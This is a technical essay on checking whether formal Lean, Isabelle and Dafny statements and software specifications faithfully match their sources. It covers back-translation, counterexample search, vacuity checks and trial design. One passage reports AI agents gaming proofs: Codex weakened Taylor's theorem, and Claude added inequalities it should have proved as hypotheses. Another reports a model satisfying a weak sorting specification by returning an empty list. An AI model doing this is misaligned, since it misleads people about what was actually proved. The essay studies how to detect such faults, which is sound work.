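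Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as stating a property. In one example, the source says that the map taking x to (x, 1) is injective and is a homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication. The Lean statement mentions only injectivity, because the map's type already makes it a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected the statement and one accepted it. A rendering that lists the type of every object would have shown all three that the property was there, though they might still have disagreed about whether that was enough.

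Reviewers for *Formal Conjectures* must know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. They also use language models to compare statements with their sources, and an automated prover looks for problems before a statement enters the collection. The paper describes direct comparison, with no step in which anyone translates the Lean back into English.

Few people know both Lean and the relevant field of mathematics, and renderings could let specialists who don't know Lean review the statements. An accurate rendering would show them most wrong quantifiers and missing hypotheses, which are the largest group of errors fixed in the collection. The maintainers say that Lean experts who don't know the field have the most trouble fixing errors that came from the source, so specialists may have an advantage there.

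The specialist is in a much weaker position when the error comes from how Lean treats a type or an operation, because nothing else on the page will explain the convention if the rendering doesn't. Someone who reads Lean can check a suspicious phrase against the code, but the specialist has to trust the translator. Lean readers should therefore keep the code in view and use the rendering as a second check. Before a specialist relies on a rendering, someone who reads Lean should check it against the code.

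### A trial that would answer the question

A trial should use errors that people or models made by accident. The fixed cases in *Formal Conjectures* are a good source because each has a version from before the fix and one from after. But automated provers exposed many of them, so the trial should also include some of the 54 errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by human review. Sixty misformalized statements, each with a corrected version, would cover all the common types. A panel of experts should agree on the label of every version, and no participant should see both versions of the same statement.

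One model should write all the renderings from the prepared code, without seeing the source. Nobody should edit them, because correcting them by hand would test a better translator than reviewers have in practice. After the trial, an expert can record which renderings omitted or repaired the error, to separate the translator's failures from the reviewers'.

Everyone would see the source statement, along with one of these:

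| Participant | Material | Statements per person |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Lean | Code | 6 |
| | Literal rendering | 6 |
| | Code and literal rendering | 6 |
| Mathematician who does not read Lean | Literal rendering | 10 |
| | Textbook rendering | 10 |

Half of the statements in each row would be misformalized, but participants would not know the proportion. They should do the work over two sessions, because people in the pilot for the Python experiment began to lose attention after ten cases. Each statement should be shown with every type of material, to different participants for each type, so that no condition gets the easier statements.

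The main outcomes are defect recall and faithful recall, reported separately because a rendering could raise one and lower the other. Participants who flag a statement should have to say what is wrong with it, and a flag for a nonexistent problem should not count as catching the error. The trial should also record time and confidence, since an increase in reviewers' confidence without an increase in accuracy would be a reason not to use renderings.

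For a rough sample size, suppose that Lean readers catch 49% of the errors from the code alone, like the Python programmers, and that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 64%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments of misformalized statements needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.49 × 0.51 + 0.64 × 0.36) / (0.64 − 0.49)² ≈ 167.

This formula treats all judgments as independent, which they are not. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, success varied more between problems than between participants. A rendering may also reveal one error and hide another, so its effect will vary from statement to statement. This variation is a reason to use as many as sixty misformalized statements and to aim for about 240 judgments per condition instead of 167.

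About 50 mathematicians who don't read Lean would be enough, because each would judge five misformalized statements per condition. Each Lean reader would judge only three per condition, so the trial would need 80 of them. Recruiting that many would be the hard part, since Mathlib has had only a little over 700 contributors in total. With 40 Lean readers, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more, even by the optimistic formula.

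## Checks that catch what reading the statement misses

Readers can miss a contradiction or a truncated subtraction even in an accurate prose translation, and they tend to accept a statement that looks right. A reviewer can also test the formal statement directly by trying values, evaluating its formulas, or attempting both to prove and to disprove it. Most of these tests don't compare the statement with the source, so they can't establish that it is faithful, but they catch some of the errors that are hardest to notice in prose.

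### Searching for a counterexample

The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote for Lean looks for values that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses but violate its conclusion. It tries integers from −10 to 10 and short lists, and uses `decide`, a tactic that settles some statements by computation. On Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, this kind of search would soon find the counterexample with zeros.

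Isabelle has two well-known tools for this. Quickcheck tests a statement on random values. Nitpick translates the statement into a simpler logic and has a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make a logical formula true, look for a small finite structure in which the statement fails. The user types either command below the lemma:

```isabelle
lemma "(a::nat) - b + b = a"
  quickcheck
  nitpick
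```

One counterexample is a = 0 and b = 1, because 0 − 1 is 0 in the natural numbers, which makes the left side 1. Similar tools are harder to build for Lean because of its richer type system, though one called Chako connects Lean to a separate model finder.

If a search finds a counterexample, the formal statement is false, so either the translation or the source is wrong. Finding none is weak evidence that the statement is true, since the smallest counterexample may be large. A search also can't expose a statement that is too weak, such as Karazoupis's weakened Goldbach conjecture, because such a statement is usually true and so has no counterexample to find.

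Changing the answer is a better test of whether a formal statement is too weak. In miniF2F's version of the 2000 AMC problem, the theorem is only that an expression is at most 112, which is still true with 113 in place of 112. If a prover can prove both versions, the statement doesn't determine the maximum.

### Hypotheses that cannot all hold

A reviewer can test whether a statement is vacuous by replacing its conclusion with `False` and searching for a counterexample. Any counterexample satisfies all the hypotheses, so finding one shows that the original statement is not vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker instead tries to show that a statement is vacuous by deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses with simple tactics.

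To test a statement that already has a proof, Mei and Douglas's program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The short proof of CombiBench's minimal-period problem would fail this test because it starts by deriving a contradiction.

The main example involves the Fresnel integral C(z), a function from optics. The reference work being formalized lists its zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane by increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a sequence that contains every zero in the quadrant, ordered by increasing *real part*. No such sequence exists, because if x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix. Distant zeros lie closer and closer to the real axis, so their mirror images have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, and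 the sequence could have no first term.

The blind rendering and all the other methods in the comparison passed this statement, and its proof compiled. A careful clause-by-clause comparison should have caught the change from "absolute value" to "real part". Correcting those words would not be enough, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no sequence that contains both can be strictly increasing in absolute value. The source leaves the reader to exclude the mirror images.

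Mei and Douglas present this as an error that only the vacuity check found, but they built the check after a review of the proof had revealed the contradiction. On three outside datasets, the check raised 39 flags, of which 21 were false alarms. It also flags any statement that a trivial tactic can prove, which includes some correct statements.

### Unguarded subtraction and division

A static checker inspects code without running it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers read a statement after Lean has worked out all the types, so they can tell subtraction of natural numbers from subtraction of integers. They then go through four steps:

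1. Find each risky operation, such as a − b in the natural numbers, a/b or √x.
2. Write down its *guard*, the condition under which it has its ordinary meaning. For these three, the guards are b ≤ a, b ≠ 0 and x ≥ 0.
3. Try to prove the guard from the theorem's hypotheses. The tactic `assumption` looks for it among them, `simp` simplifies it, and `omega` does linear arithmetic.
4. Report the operation if every attempt fails.

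Step 3 matters because a guard often follows from the hypotheses without being one of them:

| Operation | Hypotheses | Guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| n − k | 2k < n | k ≤ n | Proved, so no report |
| a / b | 0 < b | b ≠ 0 | Proved, so no report |
| p + q − n | p and q are odd primes | n ≤ p + q | Reported: the weakened Goldbach conjecture |
| 10 − x | None | x ≤ 10 | Reported, but harmless in the problem about the largest value of x(10 − x) |

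The checker catches the Goldbach error but can't tell that the last case is harmless, because it doesn't know what the subtraction is for.

The researchers estimate that the tactics prove about 60% of the guards that do hold, and the rest become false alarms. A language model can dismiss some of these by reading the surrounding code, which reduced the warnings on ProverBench from 427 to 277. The researchers report that this step lost no confirmed problem. But on a hand-labelled sample, the same model, GPT-5.2, dismissed 7 real problems, so its dismissals need spot checks when the statement is important.

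A static checker can also report nothing because the hypotheses contradict each other. Every guard then follows from them, and the tactics may well prove it. The reviewer should therefore run the vacuity check too.

### Test lemmas for new definitions

Counterexample searches and static checkers work poorly on long definitions, such as one for a new kind of graph. For definitions, *Formal Conjectures* relies on test lemmas, which are small facts that should be true if the definition is right. The collection has 2,144 test lemmas and 608 other basic results about its definitions, together over a third of all its statements. About 98% have proofs.

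One of the collection's corrected errors shows how a test lemma works. The definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. With a test added, it reads:

```lean
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

example : HasOddCoeffs (Polynomial.X + 1) := by
  sorry
```

No polynomial satisfies the Lean definition that translates back as "every coefficient of f is odd", although the translation sounds right. Trying to prove that x + 1 satisfies the definition reveals the problem, because in Lean x + 1 also has a coefficient of x², which is 0 and therefore even. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

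Another corrected definition says that a group has polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the identity is at most C·nᵈ for some C and d. The first version included n = 0, where the count is 1 but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. That forces d = 0, so only finite groups qualify. A test lemma stating that the integers, the simplest infinite group, have polynomial growth would have exposed the error.

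Good tests include an object that should satisfy the definition, one that should not, and the smallest cases. A definition that is too broad passes every positive test, so the negative tests are just as important. The person or model that wrote the definition should not choose all the tests, since the same misunderstanding could affect both the definition and the tests.

### Evaluating formulas numerically

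If a theorem states a formula, a program can calculate both sides. Mei and Douglas connect each special function in Lean to its counterpart in a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. Their program samples points that satisfy the hypotheses and compares the two sides. It can't handle most limits, infinite sums or definitions. It also tends to miss small errors in the domain, because random points rarely include an isolated value where an identity fails.

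In one of their examples, the source claims that for every suitable function f there is a constant C such that, for all m and all |z| ≤ 1,

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C |z|ᵐ⁺¹.

The Lean version is an exact translation, and every model judge accepted it. The numerical check used f(z) = eᶻ. For m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|. The claim then requires |z| ≤ C|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z|, and no constant C satisfies this as z approaches 0. The claim becomes true if f(z)/f(0) replaces the first 1, which is probably what was intended.

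### What each check added

Mei and Douglas's full method combines a direct comparison, a blind rendering, the numerical check and the vacuity check, and rejects a statement if any of them fails. They compare it with a single direct judge, GPT-5.5, on three labelled datasets. Their counts give these recalls:

| Statements | Method | Defect recall | Faithful recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | Combined | 98% | 55% |
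| | GPT-5.5 alone | 90% | 82% |
| University textbooks | Combined | 97% | 62% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 91% | 89% |
| ProofNet | Combined | 93% | 85% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 87% | 92% |

The combined method misses fewer errors but has lower macro recall on all three datasets. This comparison is partly unfair to the method because the labels are unreliable. Experts reviewed the flags on textbook statements that the dataset had labelled correct, and found 61 defects and 35 false alarms. The special-functions set, however, favors the method, because the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of the set's 289 incorrect statements.

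The paper doesn't list what each check caught alone, but subtracting the semantic check's flags (those from the model judges) from the combined total shows what the numerical and vacuity checks added:

| Statements | Semantic flags | Extra flags | Unfaithful | Error in the source | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University textbooks | 151 | 44 | 4 | 31 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 203 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
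| Research projects | 367 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

(One textbook statement seems to fall into two categories.) The extra checks mostly found errors in the source, which comparing two texts is bound to miss. They added only false alarms on the research projects, probably because few of those statements contain a formula to evaluate.

Mei and Douglas also planted 160 errors in statements about special functions. The rendering caught 152 of them, and the numerical check caught 111, including 5 that the rendering missed. Four of those 5 had lost part of the source. The rendering caught all 20 statements with impossible hypotheses, but the numerical check caught none of them, presumably because there were no valid points to sample. The combined total of 157 appears to leave out the direct comparison, because GPT-5.5 alone caught one more of the statements with lost content than the combination did.

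### Trying to prove and disprove the statement

An automated prover can try to prove both a statement and its negation. *Formal Conjectures* uses AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, for this, and the results mostly reveal misformalizations. A disproof of an easy special case is especially informative because it points to a mistake in a definition that the open problem also uses.

Failure to disprove a formal statement is only weak evidence that it was formalized correctly. AlphaProof disproved none of the collection's fixed set of 100 statements in repeated runs, although four of them are unprovable as written.

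Some proofs of open problems are genuine. The maintainers chose 100 open statements as a fixed benchmark, and 17 have since moved to the solved category, 13 of them with a formal proof. Three turned out to be already settled in the literature.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, to prove Erdős Problem 124 using a statement from *Formal Conjectures*. The problem starts with a list of different bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most one number per base, where each number has only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. For example, 20 = 13 + 7, where 13 is 111 in base 3 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

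Two papers describe the result differently. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the misformalization until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The mathematicians involved discussed this at the time in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, replied that the proof was correct and that it solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source. But Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle solved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and its proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one,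 from a 1996 paper with three coauthors.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the current page for the Lean file, states the two versions separately. The harder version uses an exponent k ≥ 1 and, for each base d, allows only numbers divisible by dᵏ. This rules out the number 1, which the easier version allows in every base. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor, because even bases would produce only even sums.

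Each paper is therefore partly right. The extra hypothesis was a fault in the Lean statement, but Aristotle's proof works without it. The result does concern a weaker problem than the one in the 1996 paper, but Erdős's own 1997 wording was already the weaker version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but also saw weak evidence against this, because the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument. No one has established that the easier version is a misformalization.

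Translating the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics could have revealed the extra hypothesis, but someone had to know the literature to find the harder problem, because comparing the statement with the 1997 text could not have revealed it.

### What a successful proof says about the statement

A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but the statement may still be weak or vacuous, which would make it easier to prove. Whether the proof is reassuring therefore depends on how surprising it is.

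In the random sample of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, 4 were unprovable and 3 too weak. Treat the other 93 as sound, and suppose that a prover succeeds on 60% of sound statements of known theorems and 90% of weak ones. These success rates are invented. After a proof, the chance that the statement is too weak is

0.03 × 0.9 / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.6) ≈ 5%.

Before the proof, the chance of a serious error was 7%, so the proof is mildly reassuring. For an open problem, suppose that the prover succeeds on 1% of sound statements and 50% of weak ones. The chance becomes

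0.03 × 0.5 / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.93 × 0.01) ≈ 62%.

The same kind of event is now strong evidence that the statement is misformalized. A very short proof of a supposedly hard theorem is suspicious for the same reason, although Problem 124 shows that the problem may just have been easy.

A reviewer can also check which hypotheses the proof uses. If the proof never uses a hypothesis that appears only in the formal statement, as with Problem 124, the reviewer can delete that hypothesis and run the proof again. If the proof never uses a hypothesis that the source needs, something is wrong. For example, a proof that doesn't use n ≥ 3 can't be proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because the equation has solutions when n = 2.

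None of this reasoning works if the prover can edit the statement. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, gave AI agents written proofs to formalize. When OpenAI's Codex couldn't prove Taylor's theorem in several variables, it weakened the statement to one variable. Claude sometimes took inequalities it should have proved and added them as hypotheses. Explicit instructions against such shortcuts helped, but the researchers still had to correct statements by hand. It is safer to settle the statement before the proof attempt and compare it afterwards with the version that was proved. The tools SafeVerify and Comparator help guard against a prover that changes the surrounding code.

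### An order of checks

The cheap checks should come first, since a statement that fails one of them isn't worth an expensive proof attempt. The costs for language models are Mei and Douglas's averages per statement:

| Order | Check | Cost | Mainly finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compile with `autoImplicit` off and print the axioms | Seconds | Mistyped names that Lean would turn into new variables, and assumed axioms |
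| 2 | Static checker, counterexample search, search for contradictory hypotheses | A little computing time | Totalized operations, false statements, vacuous statements |
| 3 | Direct comparison and blind rendering | About 10 cents | Missing, added or altered clauses |
| 4 | Numerical evaluation, if there is a formula | About 20 cents, plus setup | Wrong formulas, including in the source |
| 5 | Test lemmas and worked examples | Minutes to hours of someone's time | Wrong definitions |
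| 6 | Proof and disproof attempts | Up to $100 with an AI agent | False statements, and weak ones that are suspiciously easy |
| 7 | Rerun a finished proof with a placeholder conclusion | Almost nothing | Contradictions that step 2 missed |

Any correction creates a new statement, so the reviewer should repeat the earlier checks after making one.

An expert should review a statement, whatever the checks report, if it formalizes an open problem, if someone is about to announce a proof of it, or if it depends on definitions that no expert has reviewed. For other statements, it is worth asking an expert when a flag has no clear explanation or when two checks disagree. Mei and Douglas's dataset includes seven formulas that correct misprints in the reference work. All seven passed the numerical check but failed the comparison with the source, because the printed formulas were wrong. In Mei and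 Douglas's project, only a person can approve such a statement.

The right expert depends on the problem. Someone fluent in Lean can tell whether a truncated subtraction matters, but it took a specialist in Erdős's problems to recognize that Aristotle had solved the easier of two.

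## Applying the method to specifications of verified software

A verified program comes with a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. As with theorem statements, somebody still has to compare the specification with the source statement, which here is the *requirement*. Most of the evidence on renderings comes from mathematics, and only some of it applies to software.

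### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose that the requirement is to sort a list. Amster and colleagues imagine a specification that demands only ordered output. In Dafny it could look like this, together with a program that meets it:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the *postcondition*, which is what the method guarantees about its result. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements out of order, so the program verifies.

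To prepare the specification of `Sort` for translation, a reviewer removes the program's body and replaces the method's name with a neutral one. A blind translation would then be "Given a list s of integers, the method returns a list r of integers in which no element is smaller than an earlier one." The sentence doesn't mention s again after introducing it, so r need not have the same elements as s. Adding `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)` fixes the specification by requiring every number to occur equally often in both lists.

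Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found a subtler version of this error in a Lean task. The program has to sort a list l and remove repeats, and the specification is:

```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧
  List.Sorted Int.le result
```

A language model solved the task with a program that always returns the empty list. For an empty result, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, so the condition holds. Any ordered list of distinct elements of l also satisfies the specification.

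A rendering helps much less here. A literal rendering would be "A number is in the result exactly when it is in l and occurs once in the result, and the result is in order." Most readers would take that to mean the result contains each element of l once. They would notice the error only by trying an example, such as the one in a comment in the same file, where the right answer is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123].

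### A contract that drops the wrong element

A method's *contract* consists of its postconditions and its *preconditions*, the conditions on the input under which the guarantees apply. In another example from Amster and colleagues, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array a and return the resulting array c. The method is called `remove_front`. Its precondition is that a is not empty, and its postcondition is:

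```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, the slice `a[i..j]` starts at position i and stops just before position j. For the array [7, 8, 9], the slice in the contract is [7, 8], but it should be [8, 9] to meet the requirement.

The blind rendering describes c as the elements of a from index 0 to a.Length − 1, and adds that this means all elements except the last. The judge compared this with the requirement and reported that the contract removes the wrong end. The correct postcondition is `a[1..] == c[..]`.

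The parenthesis in the rendering is essential because positions start at 0, and "from index 0 to a.Length − 1" would normally mean the whole array. A rendering that only copied the indices would still differ from the requirement, but it would describe the code incorrectly. A translator has to spell out that a slice excludes its upper limit, as with truncated subtraction in Lean.

A reviewer who tests the contract should also choose an example in which removing the first element gives a different result from removing the last. A one-element array doesn't work, because either removal leaves it empty.

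### Faults that a proof can reveal

Both a correct sorting program and the program that returns nothing verify against the weak sorting contract, so running the verifier does not reveal the mistake. But a program that correctly removes the front element will not verify against the `remove_front` contract, and the failed proof could lead someone to the error in that contract. There is no such warning if the same person or model misread the requirement when writing both the code and the contract.

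Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, distinguish four faults. Their example is a function that must return the first position of a number k in a sorted array, or −1 if k is absent:

| Fault | Example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | The array must be strictly increasing | A wrong program verifies |
| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Any position of k will do, not just the first | A wrong program verifies |
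| Precondition admits invalid inputs | The array need not be sorted | A correct program fails to verify |
| Postcondition rejects correct outputs | −1 is never allowed | A correct program fails to verify |

A precondition works like a theorem's hypothesis, so adding one weakens the contract. If the precondition requires a strictly increasing array, as in the table, a program that returns any position of k would verify, because k can occur only once. The same program could return the wrong position of 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].

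Checking the proof does not reveal the first two faults. All 182 misformalized Dafny examples in the benchmark by Amster and colleagues still verify. An unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem makes people suspicious, but people expect a short sorting routine to verify.

Verifying other code provides a partial safeguard. If a second function relies on the sorted list having the same elements as the input, that function's proof will fail because the sorting contract doesn't guarantee this. The safeguard works only if someone verifies a function that needs the missing guarantee.

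### Why mathematics is a good testbed

Mathematics is well suited to testing a review method, mainly because most benchmark theorems have a written source statement that is usually precise enough for experts to agree on what the theorem should say. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have also fixed 291 misformalizations, so a test can include both the faulty and the corrected version of each.

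PutnamBench has the same problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain why a reviewer does better in one language. The comparison is still imperfect, because different people wrote the versions and used different libraries. Amster and colleagues found that the Lean and Isabelle statements contain different numbers of numerals in 63% of the problems they share.

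Automated provers also expose many false theorem statements, and a disproof settles the matter without any appeal to what the author intended.

### What software adds

Software requirements are often vague or unwritten. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues reported in Python projects in *SWE-Proof*. In one issue, from the plotting library Matplotlib, an axis does not adjust to fit the whole histogram when the user chooses a certain style. Its specification requires a function to return the smallest box that contains every point in a list of vertices, or nothing if the list is empty.

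An accurate translation of that specification could share no phrase with the report, which never mentions vertices or boxes. The reviewer would have to know that the library computes the axis limits from this box. The researchers themselves used the official fix and its tests to decide what the specification should be.

A requirement can look precise and still be ambiguous. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* discusses a Java method that inserts an element into a list. The requirement begins "If the index is valid". In a list of length 5, positions 0 to 4 are valid for reading, but position 5 is also valid for inserting, because the new element can go at the end. One candidate assertion excluded insertion at the end, and the judge detected the error by comparing the rendering with the requirement.

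The judge gave another candidate a perfect score, but automated tests showed that the assertion itself crashes when the inserted element is `null`, Java's value for a missing object. The rendering described the two values as equal but omitted how the code compares them. Lean's totalized operations rule out this type of error, so the list of conventions for a Lean review would not include it.

Programs also have *state*, data that changes as they run. If a method sorts an array in place, its contract has to compare the array after the call with the array before it. In Dafny the second postcondition below does this, but the first compares the final array with itself and is always true:

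```dafny
ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(a[..])
ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

Two specifications that differ in whether a value comes from before or after the call could both be translated into textbook style as "The array keeps the same elements." The translator should therefore state, for every value, which of the two it is.

Much of a specification's meaning is often in the project's own predicates and functions. Bursuc and colleagues give an example in which these went wrong in translation from Dafny to Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The original had no code for some of the functions that read the input, so the language model translating it filled in placeholders. One always returns the word "dummy", and the test for valid input always returns true. Anyone who read only the names would think the specification checks the input.

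In one problem that Agarwal and colleagues use, the program has to choose four sticks that form a rectangle and minimize P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. A model defined a helper called `score_leq` that compares two rectangles by this measure, but never used it in the postcondition. A translator who reads the whole file could easily describe the result as optimal. The method for theorem statements follows only the definitions that the statement uses, so it would leave out the helper and show that the postcondition accepts any rectangle the sticks can form.

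### How often specifications are wrong

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and had language models write programs and proofs for them. They then inspected five successful solutions for each language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

These error rates apply only to the sample, which contains at most 125 solutions and gives small sources the same weight as large ones. The sample also includes only specifications that a model managed to satisfy, so weak ones are probably more common in it than in the whole collection. Many of the bad translations were from one formal language into another, so the 15% rate is weak evidence about how well people or models formalize English requirements.

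Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, provide a small sample of naturally occurring errors. They checked a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Seventeen were outside the scope of their method, 15 of them because they needed helper functions or predicates. Six of the other 33 were wrong. In five, the English description contradicted the preconditions, and in one, the postcondition was trivial. This 18% error rate is within the range that audits have found for theorem statements, but six errors are too few for a precise estimate.

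Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for their 500 issues. They report that 56% passed an adversarial audit, but also that the failure rate was 51% for issues the model resolved and 92% for those it didn't, which would mean that fewer than half passed. Either way, a large share failed, usually because the specification covered only part of the required behavior. The quality of the specifications also mattered for resolving the issues. Models resolved 85.0% without help and 95.1% with a correct formal specification, but asking them to write their own brought no improvement.

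### How well reviewers catch the errors

Clover contains an early test of blind renderings on software. GPT-4 described each Dafny contract in English without seeing the original description, and then judged whether the two descriptions matched. It had three attempts in each run, and one match was enough to pass. There were 60 textbook programs, each with several altered versions:

| What the researchers changed | Do description and contract still match? | Rejected in one run, of 60 | Rejected after ten runs, of 60 |
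|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The description | No | 42 | 34 |
| The contract, made weaker | No | 24 | 13 |
| The contract and the code | No | 42 | 27 |
| The contract and the description, both made weaker | Yes | 24 | 4 |

In one run, the check accepted all 60 originals and rejected 40% to 70% of each altered group. (The paper prints 60% next to both counts of 24, but 24 of 60 is 40%.) The contracts in the last group agree with their descriptions, so its 24 rejections are false alarms in a review of faithfulness, and the group doesn't belong in a measure of missed errors. In the three groups with real mismatches, the check caught 108 of 180 defects, or 60%.

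Weakened contracts were the hardest to catch. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions and additions as long as the two descriptions did not contradict each other. Ten runs made this worse, because a contract had to pass only one of them. Amster and colleagues show that newer models do much better on contracts from the same collection.

Clover also tests the reverse direction, in which GPT-4 writes a new contract from the description and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the original. In one run, this check rejected 177 of the 180 mismatches, far more than the rendering did, and accepted 51 of the 60 originals. But it also rejected 44 of the 60 pairs whose contract and description had both become weaker. Invalid Dafny code caused some rejections, and GPT-4 may also have added guarantees that the weaker descriptions no longer included. The check is promising for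 precise requirements, but a vague requirement has several reasonable formalizations that are not equivalent.

Verus-SpecGym tests direct comparison, without renderings. Models wrote specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Agarwal and colleagues made the specifications executable and ran them on the official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. They then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge the 527 specifications it had written that compiled:

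| | Passed all tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge missed 49 of the 191 specifications that failed, about a quarter. Each of the 49 failed a concrete test, so these are almost certainly real errors. Some of the 26 apparent false alarms may be correct, since a specification can pass every test and still be wrong. The model was judging its own work, so a different judge might have missed fewer.

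One of the errors that execution caught would be obvious in an accurate rendering. The problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but the specification requires only that the numbers in each pair are not both even, so it accepts 3 and 6. Nobody has measured how many of the 49 missed errors a blind rendering would have exposed.

A specification that accepts everything would pass any test that uses only valid inputs and correct outputs, so the tests also need invalid inputs and wrong outputs. When Agarwal and colleagues added these, the share of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that passed fell from 76.6% to 57.8%.

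### Which findings should transfer

The rule that the translator should not see the source applies directly to software, because Amster and colleagues also tested it on Dafny. Clause-by-clause matching applies directly too. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, a two-way clause comparison did better than the other methods of comparing an assertion with its requirement. Removing comments and names that reveal the intended meaning should also carry over, as should following definitions until they reach a trusted library, because these steps address how models read formal code in general.

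Reviewers also tend to accept plausible specifications. The best evidence for this already comes from programmers, who recognized only 49% of incorrect assertions in the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues.

The error rates and recalls from mathematics probably won't transfer. Even within one study, renderings lowered defect recall on Lean and raised it on Dafny, so we have little basis for predicting their effect on Rust or Java. Software specifications also have a different mix of errors, and a method that is good at finding a wrong quantifier may be poor at detecting that a specification omits what happens after a failed network request.

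The evidence on comparing two texts also assumes that the source is complete. If the requirement is incomplete, the reviewer will find clauses in the rendering that it neither supports nor rules out. The reviewer should ask the author about these, preferably with a concrete case such as "Should inserting at position 5 of a five-element list be allowed?"

### A fair test for software

A fair test would use requirements from real projects as their users and developers wrote them, including the vague ones. The issues should be recent, because the fixes for well-known ones may be in the models' training data. Reviewers should have their usual documentation, but not the official fix. They should be allowed to answer that the requirement doesn't settle the question, and a panel of the project's developers should decide in advance when that is the right answer.

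The specifications should contain errors that people or models made by accident, and range from single functions to code spread over several files. Reviewers and translators need all the predicates, state and assumptions on which a specification depends. For the Matplotlib example, this includes the proof's axiom that a certain function returns every vertex in order.

Every label needs evidence that others can check, which could be a wrong program that verifies if the specification is too weak, or a correct output that the specification rejects if it is too strong. For specifications labeled faithful, SWE-Proof sets a good example. It requires verification to fail for the code from before the fix and for most versions of the fixed code with one operator changed. Independent model auditors then try to construct a wrong program that verifies and to find correct behavior that the specification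 forbids. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot prove that a specification matches an informal intention, so the developers should review the labels too.

The test should compare at least five methods on the same specifications: direct comparison, a blind rendering alone, a rendering with the code, execution on examples, and a fresh formalization with a proof of equivalence. All judges should have the same list of language conventions, and none should have written the specifications. The test should report defect recall separately for specifications that are too weak and those that are too strong, because a program can verify against a specification that is too weak and leave the defect unnoticed.
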